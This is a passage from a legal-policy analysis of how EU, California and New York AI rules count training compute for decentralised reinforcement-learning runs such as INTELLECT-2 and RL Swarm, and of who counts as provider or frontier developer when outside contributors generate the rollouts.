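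INTELLECT-2's filter fits this description closely, because nobody can know which groups of answers the trainer will drop until the contributors have generated them. In the example run, the rollouts the trainer keeps took 4×10^24 FLOP, and the discarded ones took 5×10^25. Without the rule on discarded data, over nine tenths of the rollout compute would be left out of the total.

The coordinator discards other rollouts only because they were late or unfinished. It didn't need these to find the good ones, so the Commission's reason doesn't quite apply. But the rule covers discarded data regardless of why the provider discarded it, and a coordinator that deliberately starts more rollouts than it needs uses the extra compute to finish sooner, so counting them seems right. Text that a cheating contributor generated with a smaller model is different, because it contributed nothing to the policy.

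The Commission also lists compute that providers need not count:

- Training a reward model (a model that scores answers) or another auxiliary model is exempt. The exemption doesn't mention running such a model to score rollouts, so under the general rule those operations probably count. INTELLECT-2 avoided the problem because ordinary programs checked the answers.
- Evaluations are exempt if they are purely diagnostic. Testing the policy on a mathematics competition every hundred steps qualifies. Running a smaller model over the tasks to remove the easy ones, as INTELLECT-2's team did, probably doesn't, because the result determines what the policy learns from.
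- Experiments are exempt if they help only through what people learn from them. The small-scale tests of delayed rollouts before INTELLECT-2 are a good example.
- Recalculating intermediate results to save memory is exempt. A trainer that recalculates token probabilities for the update itself is doing something else, and should count it.

Compute used by validators that rerun a sample of submissions is harder to classify. The reruns don't train the policy, which makes them look diagnostic, but they determine which rollouts reach the trainer. They use little compute if validators check only a small share of submissions.

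### Can anyone trace the compute?

Industry objected to the rule before it was final. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, asked the Commission to remove the rule. The paper names no author, but matching timestamps in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister (2026), suggest that it came from Microsoft. It argues that the compute spent on generating synthetic data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in a large pre-training run, and that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the parts they do use.

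Erben and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. Two identical training examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce, because one developer may generate ten answers and keep the best while another generates 100. A developer using outside data often cannot know how much compute went into it. The public dataset UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving reusable synthetic data out of the compute count, partly so that a company that generates its own data is not treated worse than one that buys it, although they acknowledge that recital 111 lists data generation among the activities that count.

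The Commission's example resolves part of this objection. If all 100 samples count, the provider can add up whole generation jobs instead of tracing compute to the ten samples it used. This overstates the total when a job produced data for several purposes, but a provider can usually estimate by how much. The objection is stronger for purchased data, since the seller may not reveal how much data it discarded.

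The objection is weakest for rollouts. The coordinator of a run like INTELLECT-2 sets the tasks and filters the results itself, so it knows what the rollouts were for even if its compute estimate is poor. The paper's objection concerns huge pre-training corpora with synthetic text scattered through them, and it is strong in that case.

The Commission kept the rule after the consultation, though it did change other parts of the text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, reports that the draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure.

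### What if the contributors' rollouts are public?

The exemptions also include compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Read literally, this exemption lets a coordinator remove 5.4×10^25 FLOP from the example run's total just by posting every rollout on a public website.

The Commission's reason for the exemption, however, is that such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". A developer that collects text from the web cannot tell which pages a model wrote, let alone how much compute went into them. The coordinator, by contrast, ordered the rollouts and receives each one labelled with a task and a training step, so it still knows where they came from after they are published.

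The literal reading also has odd results. The Commission doesn't specify when the data must become public, so a coordinator could train in private, publish on the last day and halve its total without changing what the model can do. If it published only the rollouts it trained on, the discarded ones would presumably still count, and the total would fall only to 1.02×10^26. To halve the total, it would also have to publish the discarded rollouts, which come to about 250 trillion tokens.

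The Commission doesn't defend the exemption as a reward for openness, though one could. A coordinator could also respond that the wording is clear and that the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on it. That response might protect the coordinator from a fine, but it would be less persuasive before the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means and isn't bound by the guidelines, particularly as recital 111 doesn't distinguish public from private data. The exemption is probably better read as covering public data that a provider finds, not data it commissions and then releases.

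A coordinator that wanted the exemption would also have to argue that rollouts are synthetic data. If they are a stage of the training procedure, the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities applies instead.

INTELLECT-2 does not provide a test case. Prime Intellect released the model, code and training tasks, but does not seem to have released the contributors' rollouts.

### California names reinforcement learning

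California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (section 22757.11(i), in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). That total includes compute for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding model.

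The definition does not mention data generation. A coordinator could argue that the legislature knew about synthetic data, which the European recital mentions, and chose to leave it out. The coordinator could add that a model is "trained" only when its weights change, and that a court should not read an unclear definition broadly when penalties depend on it.

The argument for counting rollouts is simpler and better supported by the Act's wording. The Act covers computing *for* reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, rollouts are the trials, and engineers would normally describe generating them as part of the training run. The Act's list also begins with "shall include", so it need not be complete. The wording doesn't depend on whose machines do the computing, although who counts as the frontier developer is a separate question.

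If this is right, rollouts count in California because they are part of reinforcement learning, even if they are made public. Other generated data may be treated differently. Suppose the coordinator has a finished model write 100 trillion tokens of solutions, picks the best and fine-tunes a new model on them. In the EU, the compute used to generate them counts as long as the data stays private. In California, it is doubtful that it counts, because it was used to make a dataset and the list includes only the later fine-tuning. A developer close to the 10^26 threshold would therefore have a reason to generate data in large batches before the training run instead of during it, even if the resulting models were equally capable.

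California and the EU also differ on integer operations, which some systems use to run models with 8-bit whole numbers, saving memory and time. California's Act explicitly counts these operations. The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so rollouts generated in integer arithmetic might add little to the European total. It would be strange for the result to depend on the type of arithmetic, and the Commission's rule that precision makes no difference suggests it would resist this argument, but that rule also refers to floating-point precision.

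Applied to the example run, the readings give these totals:

| Reading | Rollout compute counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| EU, update definition read narrowly | None | 5.2×10^25 |
| EU, cumulative definition, private rollouts | 5.4×10^25 | 1.06×10^26 |
| EU, cumulative definition, every rollout public, exemption read literally | None | 5.2×10^25 |
| EU, cumulative definition, only the rollouts used for updates public | 5.0×10^25 | 1.02×10^26 |
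| California, rollouts are computing for reinforcement learning | 5.4×10^25 | 1.06×10^26 |
| California, only updates count | None | 5.2×10^25 |

In Europe, the model is above 10^25 FLOP on every reading, so the choice of reading affects only the figure the provider reports. In California, the choice determines whether the model is a frontier model. For a run one tenth the size, it would determine whether the model crosses the European threshold, since the total would be 5.2×10^24 FLOP without rollouts and 1.06×10^25 with them.

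California may clarify this soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the Act will apply to them. This is hard to tell with rollouts, because the compute total depends on how many the coordinator discards.

### Where one run ends

Even if rollouts count as training compute, someone has to decide which model they count toward. Reinforcement learning has no natural end, so a coordinator can pause, release a version, collect new tasks and continue from the same weights a month later.

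The Commission defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on the provider's behalf, before or after release. Contributors who generate rollouts for a provider are presumably working on its behalf. A new name or version number doesn't reset the compute count, and any training after release adds to it.

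Providers have to estimate this total before the large pre-training run and keep monitoring it afterwards. Once they know a model will pass 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. In the run one tenth the size, the total would cross the threshold about 91% of the way through the reinforcement learning, assuming the work proceeds evenly. A coordinator that planned the run properly should know well before then that it will cross, but one that accepts rollouts for as long as volunteers turn up may not.

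The lifecycle rule assumes one provider throughout, and the Commission notes that different considerations apply when another actor modifies the model. But under Annex A.1, if a developer starts from existing weights, the compute that produced them counts toward the new model's total. The coordinator in the example run therefore includes the base model's 4×10^25 in the policy's total, even though another company used that compute. California's definition gives the same total because it adds the original training run to the later reinforcement learning.

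In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger parent model, and the compute used to train the parent is exempt. If the coordinator had trained a fresh model on the base model's answers instead of copying its weights, the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train the base model would not have counted. Only the compute for generating the answers and training on them would count, even though the new model might inherit much of the base model's ability.

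### Merged weights and restarts

Developers sometimes train several copies of a model separately and average their weights. Annex A.1 includes the compute behind all the combined weights, but doesn't address copies that share a base. Suppose the coordinator splits the example run into two branches, each with half the contributors and half the updates, and merges them at the end. Each branch totals 7.3×10^25 FLOP, including the base model. Adding the two gives 1.46×10^26 FLOP, which counts the base model twice.

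Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding the compute unique to each branch. That gives 1.06×10^26, the same as for a single run, and seems clearly right. For separate models that a developer combines into a mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the largest component. Under that rule, the two branches would come to 7.3×10^25, below California's threshold, although the contributors and the trainer had done as much work as before. They recognise that developers could hide compute this way and suggest revisiting the rule if that happens. The Commission's text has no such rule and appears to require the sum.

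Restarts raise a similar problem. Suppose training becomes unstable three quarters of the way through the example run, and the coordinator goes back to the halfway version and repeats the lost quarter. By the end, the machines have done about 1.22×10^26 FLOP of work, but only 1.06×10^26 of it contributed to the final weights. Erben and colleagues would not count abandoned branches, and the Commission's exemption for failed experiments suggests the same, though it doesn't mention restarts.

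Rollouts complicate this because they can survive a restart. The trainer's abandoned updates are lost, but the coordinator may still have the contributors' text on disk. If it trains on that text again after the restart, the 1.35×10^25 FLOP used to generate it contributed to the final model and should count, bringing the total to about 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Two coordinators with the same hardware bills could therefore have different totals, depending on whether they kept and reused the text.

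### One rollout, many models

The same rollouts can also train models that belong to different companies. If three companies each train a model on the example run's private rollouts, Annex A.1 requires all three to count the 5.4×10^25 FLOP used to generate them. Their combined totals then include 1.62×10^26 FLOP of rollout compute, three times what the contributors performed.

This is the normal situation in RL Swarm, a system launched in 2025 by Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on other people's computers. RL Swarm has no central trainer. Each peer has its own model and a supply of tasks with checkable answers. In a typical round, the peer's model writes several answers to each task, and the peer shares some of these rollouts as plain text, along with what others need to check them. The peer then builds a training batch from its own rollouts and some from other peers,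 scores them, and updates its own weights. Peers never exchange weights or corrections, so they can run models of different sizes and designs. Gensyn reported that small models learned better from an even mix of their own and borrowed rollouts than from their own alone.

That result bears on the earlier argument about direct contributions. If other people's rollouts can be as useful as a model's own, rollouts are not very specific to the model that generated them, and the test Erben and colleagues proposed gives some reason to leave them out of the count.

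It also makes the totals hard to define. Take a swarm of ten peers with equal models. Each spends one unit of compute generating 100 rollouts, then trains on 50 of its own and 50 from the other peers' 900. The swarm as a whole has spent ten units. There are at least three ways to charge each model:

- Counting only the rollouts it trained on gives one unit per model and ten in total. The sum matches the physical figure, but only because rollouts that nobody used offset those that several peers used.
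- Counting everything the peer generated, plus what it borrowed, gives 1.5 units per model and 15 in total.
- Counting every rollout the peer could choose from gives ten units per model and 100 in total.

The last method follows the Commission's example of 100 samples most closely if each peer searches the whole pool for the best rollouts. If peers pick at random, the rollouts they don't pick weren't needed, so counting them makes little sense. If anyone can join the swarm and read the rollouts, they may be publicly accessible, so each model's rollout compute could be zero. The reason for that exemption fits a peer better than a coordinator, since a peer that receives a stranger's text may not know which model wrote it or how many attempts it took.

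The difference can be enormous with many contributors. Suppose the 10,000 contributors in the example run were peers, each training its own copy of the base model with a ten-thousandth of the update compute. Charging every model for the whole pool gives about 9.4×10^25 FLOP each, and the sum across models is nearly 9,000 times the compute that the machines and the base model's developer actually used. Counting only the rollouts each peer trained on gives about 4.0×10^25 FLOP per model, almost all of it from the base model.

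Totals can add up to more than the physical compute without being wrong, because a threshold is supposed to indicate what one model might be able to do, and two models can learn from the same text. The sum would mislead only someone who used it to estimate how much hardware was running. Counting the whole pool toward each peer is still a poor measure, because each of these peers would have trained on about 2 billion tokens, against 20 trillion for the policy in the example run, yet its total would be only 11% lower. With either way of counting, none of the 10,000 models would reach California's threshold, while a single policy trained with the same machines and the same amount of work would.

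## When is the coordinator charged with compute it did not supply?

The coordinator's own machines do only 1.2×10^25 FLOP of the example run's 1.06×10^26. If the law charges the coordinator with only that part, it looks like a mid-sized developer, even though the model it releases is over California's threshold. The European rules mostly avoid this problem because they count compute toward a model and then identify whoever developed and released it. In California and New York, a developer's duties depend on how much compute that person used, and it is much less clear whether this includes work done on other people's machines.

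### What the coordinator decides

In a run like INTELLECT-2, a contributor decides little more than when to switch its machine on. The coordinator chooses the base model, the tasks and the scoring rule, decides which rollouts the trainer uses, and can stop the run at any time. It also decides whether to release the trained model and under what name.

The coordinator's choices also determine how much rollout compute the run needs. In the example run, more than nine tenths of that compute goes into rollouts the trainer discards. The coordinator, unlike a contributor, could reduce this waste by choosing tasks closer to the policy's ability.

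When a company trains a model on rented cloud servers, hardly anyone would call the cloud provider the developer. Using 10,000 small suppliers instead of one large one doesn't obviously change who is training the model. If compute counted only against the owner of the hardware, a developer could stay under any compute threshold by selling its data centre and renting it back.

The coordinator is also best able to carry out the duties, which include assessing what the model can do, publishing information about it and reporting serious incidents. Someone who supplied a ten-thousandth of the rollouts can't do much of this.

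The coordinator doesn't control the contributors' machines and can't measure their FLOP directly, and in a volunteer project it may not know how many people will contribute. These are reasons to allow some error in its estimate, but probably not to leave the rollouts out, since it can count tokens as they arrive and stop accepting them before it reaches a threshold. The case for charging the coordinator is weaker the less it does, and it fails altogether in a swarm where each peer trains its own model.

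### Who is a provider in the EU?

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and then places the model on the market under its own name or brand. It makes no difference whether users have to pay. The definition doesn't mention hardware.

In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, company A has company B develop a model on its behalf, and A is the provider if it places the model on the market. A coordinator that pays for rollouts is in a similar position, but it also updates the model itself, so it has an even weaker argument that somebody else developed the model.

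Another example, closer to a volunteer project, is a consortium that has different individuals or organisations develop a model for it and places the model on the market. The provider is then "usually" the consortium's coordinator, though it might be the consortium itself, and the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment. It doesn't explain when the coordinator would not be the provider. One plausible exception is a foundation that merely hires a firm to run the trainer. The firm coordinates the work, but the foundation has the model developed and releases it under its own name.

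The definition also requires the provider to place the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading the weights to a public repository is enough, and the company that hosts the repository doesn't become the provider. A coordinator that never releases the model can still be covered if it uses the model internally for work that is essential to a service it sells. Being based outside the EU doesn't exempt a coordinator. Free release by a purely non-commercial group might fall outside the definition, but a start-up that gives a model away to attract customers would have trouble arguing that its release was non-commercial.

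Outside contributors receive the weights long before the official release, so it can be unclear when the coordinator places the model on the market. Sharing the weights looks like part of development if contributors may use them only to generate rollouts. But if the coordinator lets them keep each version and use it as they like, it may have placed the model on the market earlier than it intended. The guidelines don't address this case.

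### When somebody else made the base model

A coordinator that trained its own base model is the provider, and all 1.06×10^26 FLOP count toward its model. But the coordinator in the example run modified another company's model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. The Commission has a separate test for that case.

A downstream modifier, meaning someone who changes a model without acting for its original provider, becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is

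compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The guidelines refer to the compute "used for the modification" without specifying who must have used it, so if rollouts count as training compute at all, it shouldn't matter that outsiders generated them. A footnote also supports looking at the coordinator. When it is unclear whether the original provider or somebody downstream modified a model, the Commission considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. Its example is fine-tuning through an API, where a customer orders changes to a model that stays on the provider's servers. Contributors hold copies of the weights, but they have no say in the next version.

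The case for counting rollouts is much stronger under the cumulative definition of training compute, which applies to models with systemic risk. Rollouts are therefore more likely to make a coordinator a provider if the coordinator starts from a very large base model.

Sometimes the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it either. The Commission then substitutes a fixed value:

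- If the original model has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP.
- Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

The substitute is nearly always stricter than the real figure, because a model with systemic risk has normally used more than 10^25 FLOP and an ordinary general-purpose model more than 10^23. A coordinator therefore has good reason to look for the real figure. The rule is harder to apply if the coordinator doesn't know whether the original model has systemic risk, because finding out often requires the missing compute figure.

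Some of the Commission's reasons for the one-third threshold fit reinforcement learning better than others. One is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. This applies fully to a coordinator that trains someone else's model to, say, find software flaws. Another is that so much compute implies a significant amount of new data, which matters for the duties on copyright and on summarising training content. That reason is weaker for rollouts, because the policy generates them. The relative threshold also assumes that compute grows with the number of weights and training examples, but a coordinator can multiply its rollout compute by choosing tasks badly and discarding most of the results.

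The one-third threshold is only indicative, so a coordinator above it could argue that its run changed the model very little. INTELLECT-2's small gains suggest this can happen. Conversely, a short run that gave a model a dangerous new skill could make its coordinator a provider even well below the threshold. The European Commission's FAQ describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional. That was a fair description of fine-tuning in 2025, but it may not stay true if reinforcement learning keeps growing.

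### INTELLECT-2 is far below the line

Alibaba made INTELLECT-2's base model from Qwen2.5-32B, which took roughly 3.5×10^24 FLOP to pre-train. A third of that is about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. The estimate is based on 18 trillion training tokens, a figure partly supported by a worked example in the guidelines. The example uses an unnamed model with 1.54 billion weights and 18 trillion training tokens, which looks like a small member of the same family.

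The true threshold is somewhat higher than 1.2×10^24 FLOP, because Alibaba's own reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B also counts toward the original model's compute. The higher estimate for INTELLECT-2, including every rollout, was 7×10^21 FLOP, so the run would have had to be more than 160 times larger to reach even 1.2×10^24.

Prime Intellect couldn't have used the substitute value, because anyone who knows the number of weights and tokens can estimate the original compute. With the substitute value, the threshold would have been 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about 35 times lower. INTELLECT-2 would still have been below it, but only by a factor of about five. That isn't a very large margin when both the number of steps and the length of the rollouts are guesses.

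On these figures, Prime Intellect did not become the provider of a new general-purpose model under the Commission's indicator. INTELLECT-2 also came out before the duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gives providers of earlier models until August 2027 to comply.

### The example run crosses it because of the rollouts

The base model in the example run took 4×10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 1.33×10^25 FLOP. The coordinator's updates alone come to 1.2×10^25 FLOP, 10% below the threshold. Updates and rollouts together come to 6.6×10^25 FLOP, almost five times the threshold.

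The gap is 1.33×10^24 FLOP, about 2.5% of the rollout compute, and 247 of the 10,000 contributors would be enough to fill it. The rollouts that the trainer keeps took 4×10^24 FLOP, which is more than the gap, so the result does not depend on counting discarded work.

The base model is presumed to have systemic risk, so the cumulative definition should apply and the rollouts should count. The coordinator would then be a provider. If it could exclude the rollouts, for example by publishing them all and relying on the literal exemption for public data, it would fall just below the threshold and would not be a provider, despite using more than 10^25 FLOP on updates alone.

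Leaving out the rollouts would not reliably keep the coordinator under the line. Counting the trainer's additional passes could raise update compute to 2.0×10^25 FLOP, which is over the line on its own. Updates alone would also be over the line if the base model took less than 3.6×10^25 FLOP. If the coordinator could neither learn nor estimate the base model's compute, the substitute line of 3.3×10^24 FLOP would apply, and updates alone exceed that too. With the rollouts included, the coordinator is over the line even if the base model took three times the estimated compute.

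The coordinator could try to stay below a third of the base model's compute by pausing to release a version after each fifth of the work, but the Commission would probably add the releases together. Each modification would use 1.32×10^25 FLOP, just under a third, and the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications by the same modifier add up. However, they treat everything a provider does to its own model as one lifecycle, and it would be odd to treat a modifier more leniently.

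The duties of a coordinator that becomes a provider this way depend on the base model. If the base model is an ordinary one, the duties on documentation, copyright and training content cover only the modification. In the example run, the Commission would presume that the new model has high-impact capabilities like its parent, so the coordinator would have the full duties for systemic risk. It would have to report the compute to the Commission to two significant figures (1.1×10^26 here) and explain how it estimated it, even though it supplied only a ninth of the total. An open-source licence wouldn't remove these duties.

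Those duties also include adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's lifecycle. A coordinator that intends to keep the weights secret probably could not meet this duty while 10,000 outsiders hold copies of them.

### Whose compute has the coordinator "used" in California?

California's duties apply to a "frontier developer". Section 22757.11(h), in AGORA's copy of the law, defines this as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model and has "used, or intends to use" at least the computing power specified in subdivision (i) with respect to that model. Subdivision (i) contains the 10^26 threshold and the rule on later modifications.

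The coordinator in the example run adjusted the weights of a model whose total compute is above 10^26, so it has probably trained a frontier model. If it had hired a firm to operate the trainer, "initiated the training" would describe its role well. But the phrase may be mainly about timing. "Has trained" pairs naturally with "has used", and "initiated the training" with "intends to use", so that the law can apply to a run before it is finished. On either reading, a person who starts a run must also have used, or intend to use, the required compute.

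On the narrow reading, only the coordinator's own compute counts, which is 1.2×10^25 operations in the example run. The bill's history gives this reading some support. In July 2025, the definition covered anyone who had trained, or initiated the training of, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). The words about what "the person" has used came later, and courts generally assume that added words have a purpose.

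A coordinator could also argue from how the law treats corporate groups. A company's revenue includes that of its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner), but the definition of a frontier developer has no such rule for compute. The coordinator could argue that if the legislature didn't add up compute even within a corporate group, it can't have meant to add up compute from 10,000 strangers' machines.

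The broader reading covers all compute used at the coordinator's direction, 6.6×10^25 in the example run. In ordinary language, a company that rents servers has used their computing power even though it doesn't own them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last days before the bill passed, describes a frontier developer as someone who "has access to the level of compute required". Access is broader than ownership, and contributors' machines fit the term reasonably well. A court may consult a committee analysis when a law's wording is unclear, although the analysis isn't itself law.

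The broader reading seems better, mainly because the narrow one would either exempt developers that rent their hardware or require a distinction between renting and other arrangements that the text doesn't contain. The broader reading applies most clearly to rented machines, and almost as clearly to paid nodes, because these run the coordinator's software on the coordinator's tasks. A coordinator doesn't pay volunteers and can't order them to continue, but an organisation can use donated resources too. The argument is weakest where a coordinator buys finished text from a firm that chose its own tasks and model, which is closer to buying data than to using a computer.

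### The base model may matter more than the rollouts

Even on the broader reading, the coordinator in the example run has used only 6.6×10^25. It reaches 10^26 only if it is also charged with the 4×10^25 that another company used to train the base model.

The argument for adding the base model's compute relies on subdivision (i), whose total includes the original training run. Subdivision (h) refers to the specifications in (i), so one could count the same total when asking whether the coordinator trained a model that meets them.

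But that reading makes the words "the person has used" nearly redundant. Suppose a small company spends 10^20 FLOP on adapting an open model that took 2×10^26 FLOP to train. If the original run counts as compute the company used, the company becomes a frontier developer. A legislature worried about burdening smaller companies is very unlikely to have intended that result. More likely, subdivision (i) determines whether the model is a frontier model, and subdivision (h) requires the person to have used the threshold amount of compute itself.

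This isn't conclusive. The added words may only have been meant to cover unfinished runs, and the small company could perhaps be excluded for another reason, such as that minor fine-tuning arguably isn't a "material modification". Still, excluding the base model seems somewhat more likely to be right.

If so, the example run produces a frontier model without a frontier developer. The coordinator used 6.6×10^25 operations and the base model's developer used 4×10^25, so neither reaches the 10^26 threshold. To be covered, the coordinator would have to make its reinforcement learning run about 1.5 times as large.

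If the coordinator trained the base model itself, its own compute is 5.2×10^25, and the contributors' rollouts bring the total to 1.06×10^26. The coordinator is then a frontier developer under the broader reading, which counts the rollouts, but not under the narrow one.

The 2025 Act has no separate compute threshold for those who modify existing models, though California's legislature had considered one before. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the bill the governor vetoed in 2024, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations. That threshold wouldn't have settled the example run, whose base model was too small to be covered, but it would have given coordinators that start from larger models a clear number.

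### Revenue decides how heavy the duties are

A coordinator that is a frontier developer has fairly light duties unless it is a large frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Running the coordinator's tasks does not by itself make a contributor an affiliate, so contributors' revenue doesn't count toward that threshold.

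Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, including details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments. The penalties in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) apply to large frontier developers.

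A coordinator's revenue is a poor guide to what it can do with outside contributors. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations normally takes a great deal of money, so developers that do it tend to have high revenue or at least rich investors. This may not be true of a coordinator whose volunteers pay for their own electricity. It could release a frontier model with almost no income and be required to provide little more than a page of basic facts about it.

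California's law settles the question of early copies, which the European guidelines leave open. Under the California law, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party primarily to develop it. Sending weights to contributors during training therefore doesn't trigger the transparency report if the main reason for sending them is to generate rollouts.

### New York has a wider definition of "person"

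New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act uses California's definitions of a frontier model and frontier developer almost word for word, including "has used, or intends to use", so it has the same uncertainty about outside compute.

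Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the definition as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on models developed by others. That seems right, but a coordinator does more than that because it retrains the model.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a link to New York and an exemption for universities. For outside rollouts, the difference in how they treat the term "person" may matter more. California's chapter doesn't define it, but in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) it includes joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert".

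A regulator could argue that the coordinator and its contributors are such a group. The group as a whole used 6.6×10^25 operations in the example run, so the regulator wouldn't need to decide whether the coordinator "used" machines it didn't own. Acting in concert normally suggests an agreement or common plan. Contributors who accept the same terms to train the same model might satisfy that, while a cloud company with thousands of unrelated customers probably wouldn't. Even if the group counts as the developer, it is still unclear which member has to do the paperwork.

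The group's total also excludes the compute used to train the base model, because a company that published the weights and had no further contact with the coordinator isn't acting in concert with anyone. The group therefore remains below 10^26. If the coordinator had trained the base model itself, the total would exceed 10^26.

A scattered pool of machines can easily create the required link to New York. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state. If generating rollouts is part of developing a model, a single contributor in Brooklyn might be enough, even when the coordinator is in another country. Accredited universities in New York are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so a university there could coordinate a run for such research without the duties a company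 would have.

The revenue test is again $500 million, and the main civil penalties again apply to large frontier developers, with maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York allows only 72 hours for reporting most critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

Applied to the example run, the tests give these results:

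| Test | Compute charged to the coordinator | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, one third of the base model, updates only | 1.2×10^25 | 1.33×10^25 | Not a provider |
| EU, one third of the base model, updates and rollouts | 6.6×10^25 | 1.33×10^25 | Provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| EU, base model's compute unknown and impossible to estimate, updates only | 1.2×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | Provider, with systemic-risk duties |
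| California and New York, own compute | 1.2×10^25 | 10^26 | Not a frontier developer |
| California and New York, own and directed compute | 6.6×10^25 | 10^26 | Not a frontier developer |
| California and New York, base model added | 1.06×10^26 | 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| California and New York, if the coordinator trained the base model, own and directed compute | 1.06×10^26 | 10^26 | Frontier developer |

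### Who could settle it?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of these questions for a run with outside contributors. The Commission's statement about consortium coordinators is the closest to an official answer, but it is only an example in guidelines that don't bind the Court of Justice.

In California, nobody seems to have decided whether "used" covers compute that other people supply or another company's base model. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department reviews only comments it received before 1 June 2026 and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a person is covered. Adding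 "directly or through others" after "has used" would resolve the question about rollouts but not the one about the base model.

New York could act faster. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and may adopt regulations to implement it. The office could use those regulations to explain when a person has used computing power that belongs to someone else.

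## Can the contributors be responsible, or is it nobody?

If the law doesn't charge the coordinator with the rollouts, the obvious alternative is to charge the people who generated them. In the example run, the contributors did about half of all the computation, and 82% of what came after the base model. But they did it in 10,000 equal parts of 5.4×10^21 FLOP, each about 1/19 of the European threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model and 1/18,500 of California's threshold.

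### What a contributor knows and controls

No contributor's share of the compute comes near a threshold, so charging each one with only that share would achieve nothing. Charging each one with the total would require 10,000 people to assess and report on the same model. Neither European nor Californian law seems to do this. A contributor doesn't release the model, and it is hard to argue that someone who supplied a ten-thousandth of the rollouts has trained it.

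A contributor also can't work out the run's total compute. In a system like INTELLECT-2, it can see the current step number and may know how many rollouts each step uses. From these and the model's size, it could estimate the compute behind the rollouts that the trainer kept. This estimate would leave out the rollouts that others generated and the trainer threw away, so in the example run it would cover less than a tenth of the rollout compute. Even a contributor that learned the run was about to cross a threshold could only switch off its own machine, which would lower the total by 0.005%.

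The better argument for holding contributors responsible is that a regulator may be able to reach many of them even when the coordinator is anonymous or based in a country that won't enforce the law. A ban on knowingly contributing to an unlawful run could work without anyone adding up FLOP, but contributors would need some way to learn which runs are unlawful, such as a public list. The European, Californian and New York laws contain no such ban.

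### One large supplier

Suppose instead that a single cloud company generates 90% of the rollouts. It then supplies 4.9×10^25 FLOP, almost five times the European threshold for systemic risk. It still normally counts as neither the provider under European law nor a frontier developer under California law, because renting out machines isn't developing a model.

The size of a supplier's share has little effect on who counts as the developer. But a large supplier can find out more and prevent more, since the run would stop without it. That is a reason to give large suppliers duties to check and report, which they can carry out, rather than a developer's duty to assess the model.

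A supplier comes closer to being a developer when it takes a stake in the project. If it accepts a share of the model's revenue instead of a fee, a regulator could call the two companies a joint venture, which New York law treats as a person. If it controls the coordinator, its revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. A cloud company whose software also updates the weights, as Prime Intellect's does in Lab, has arguably done some of the training, although its customer chose the tasks.

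### Rules that apply to the hardware

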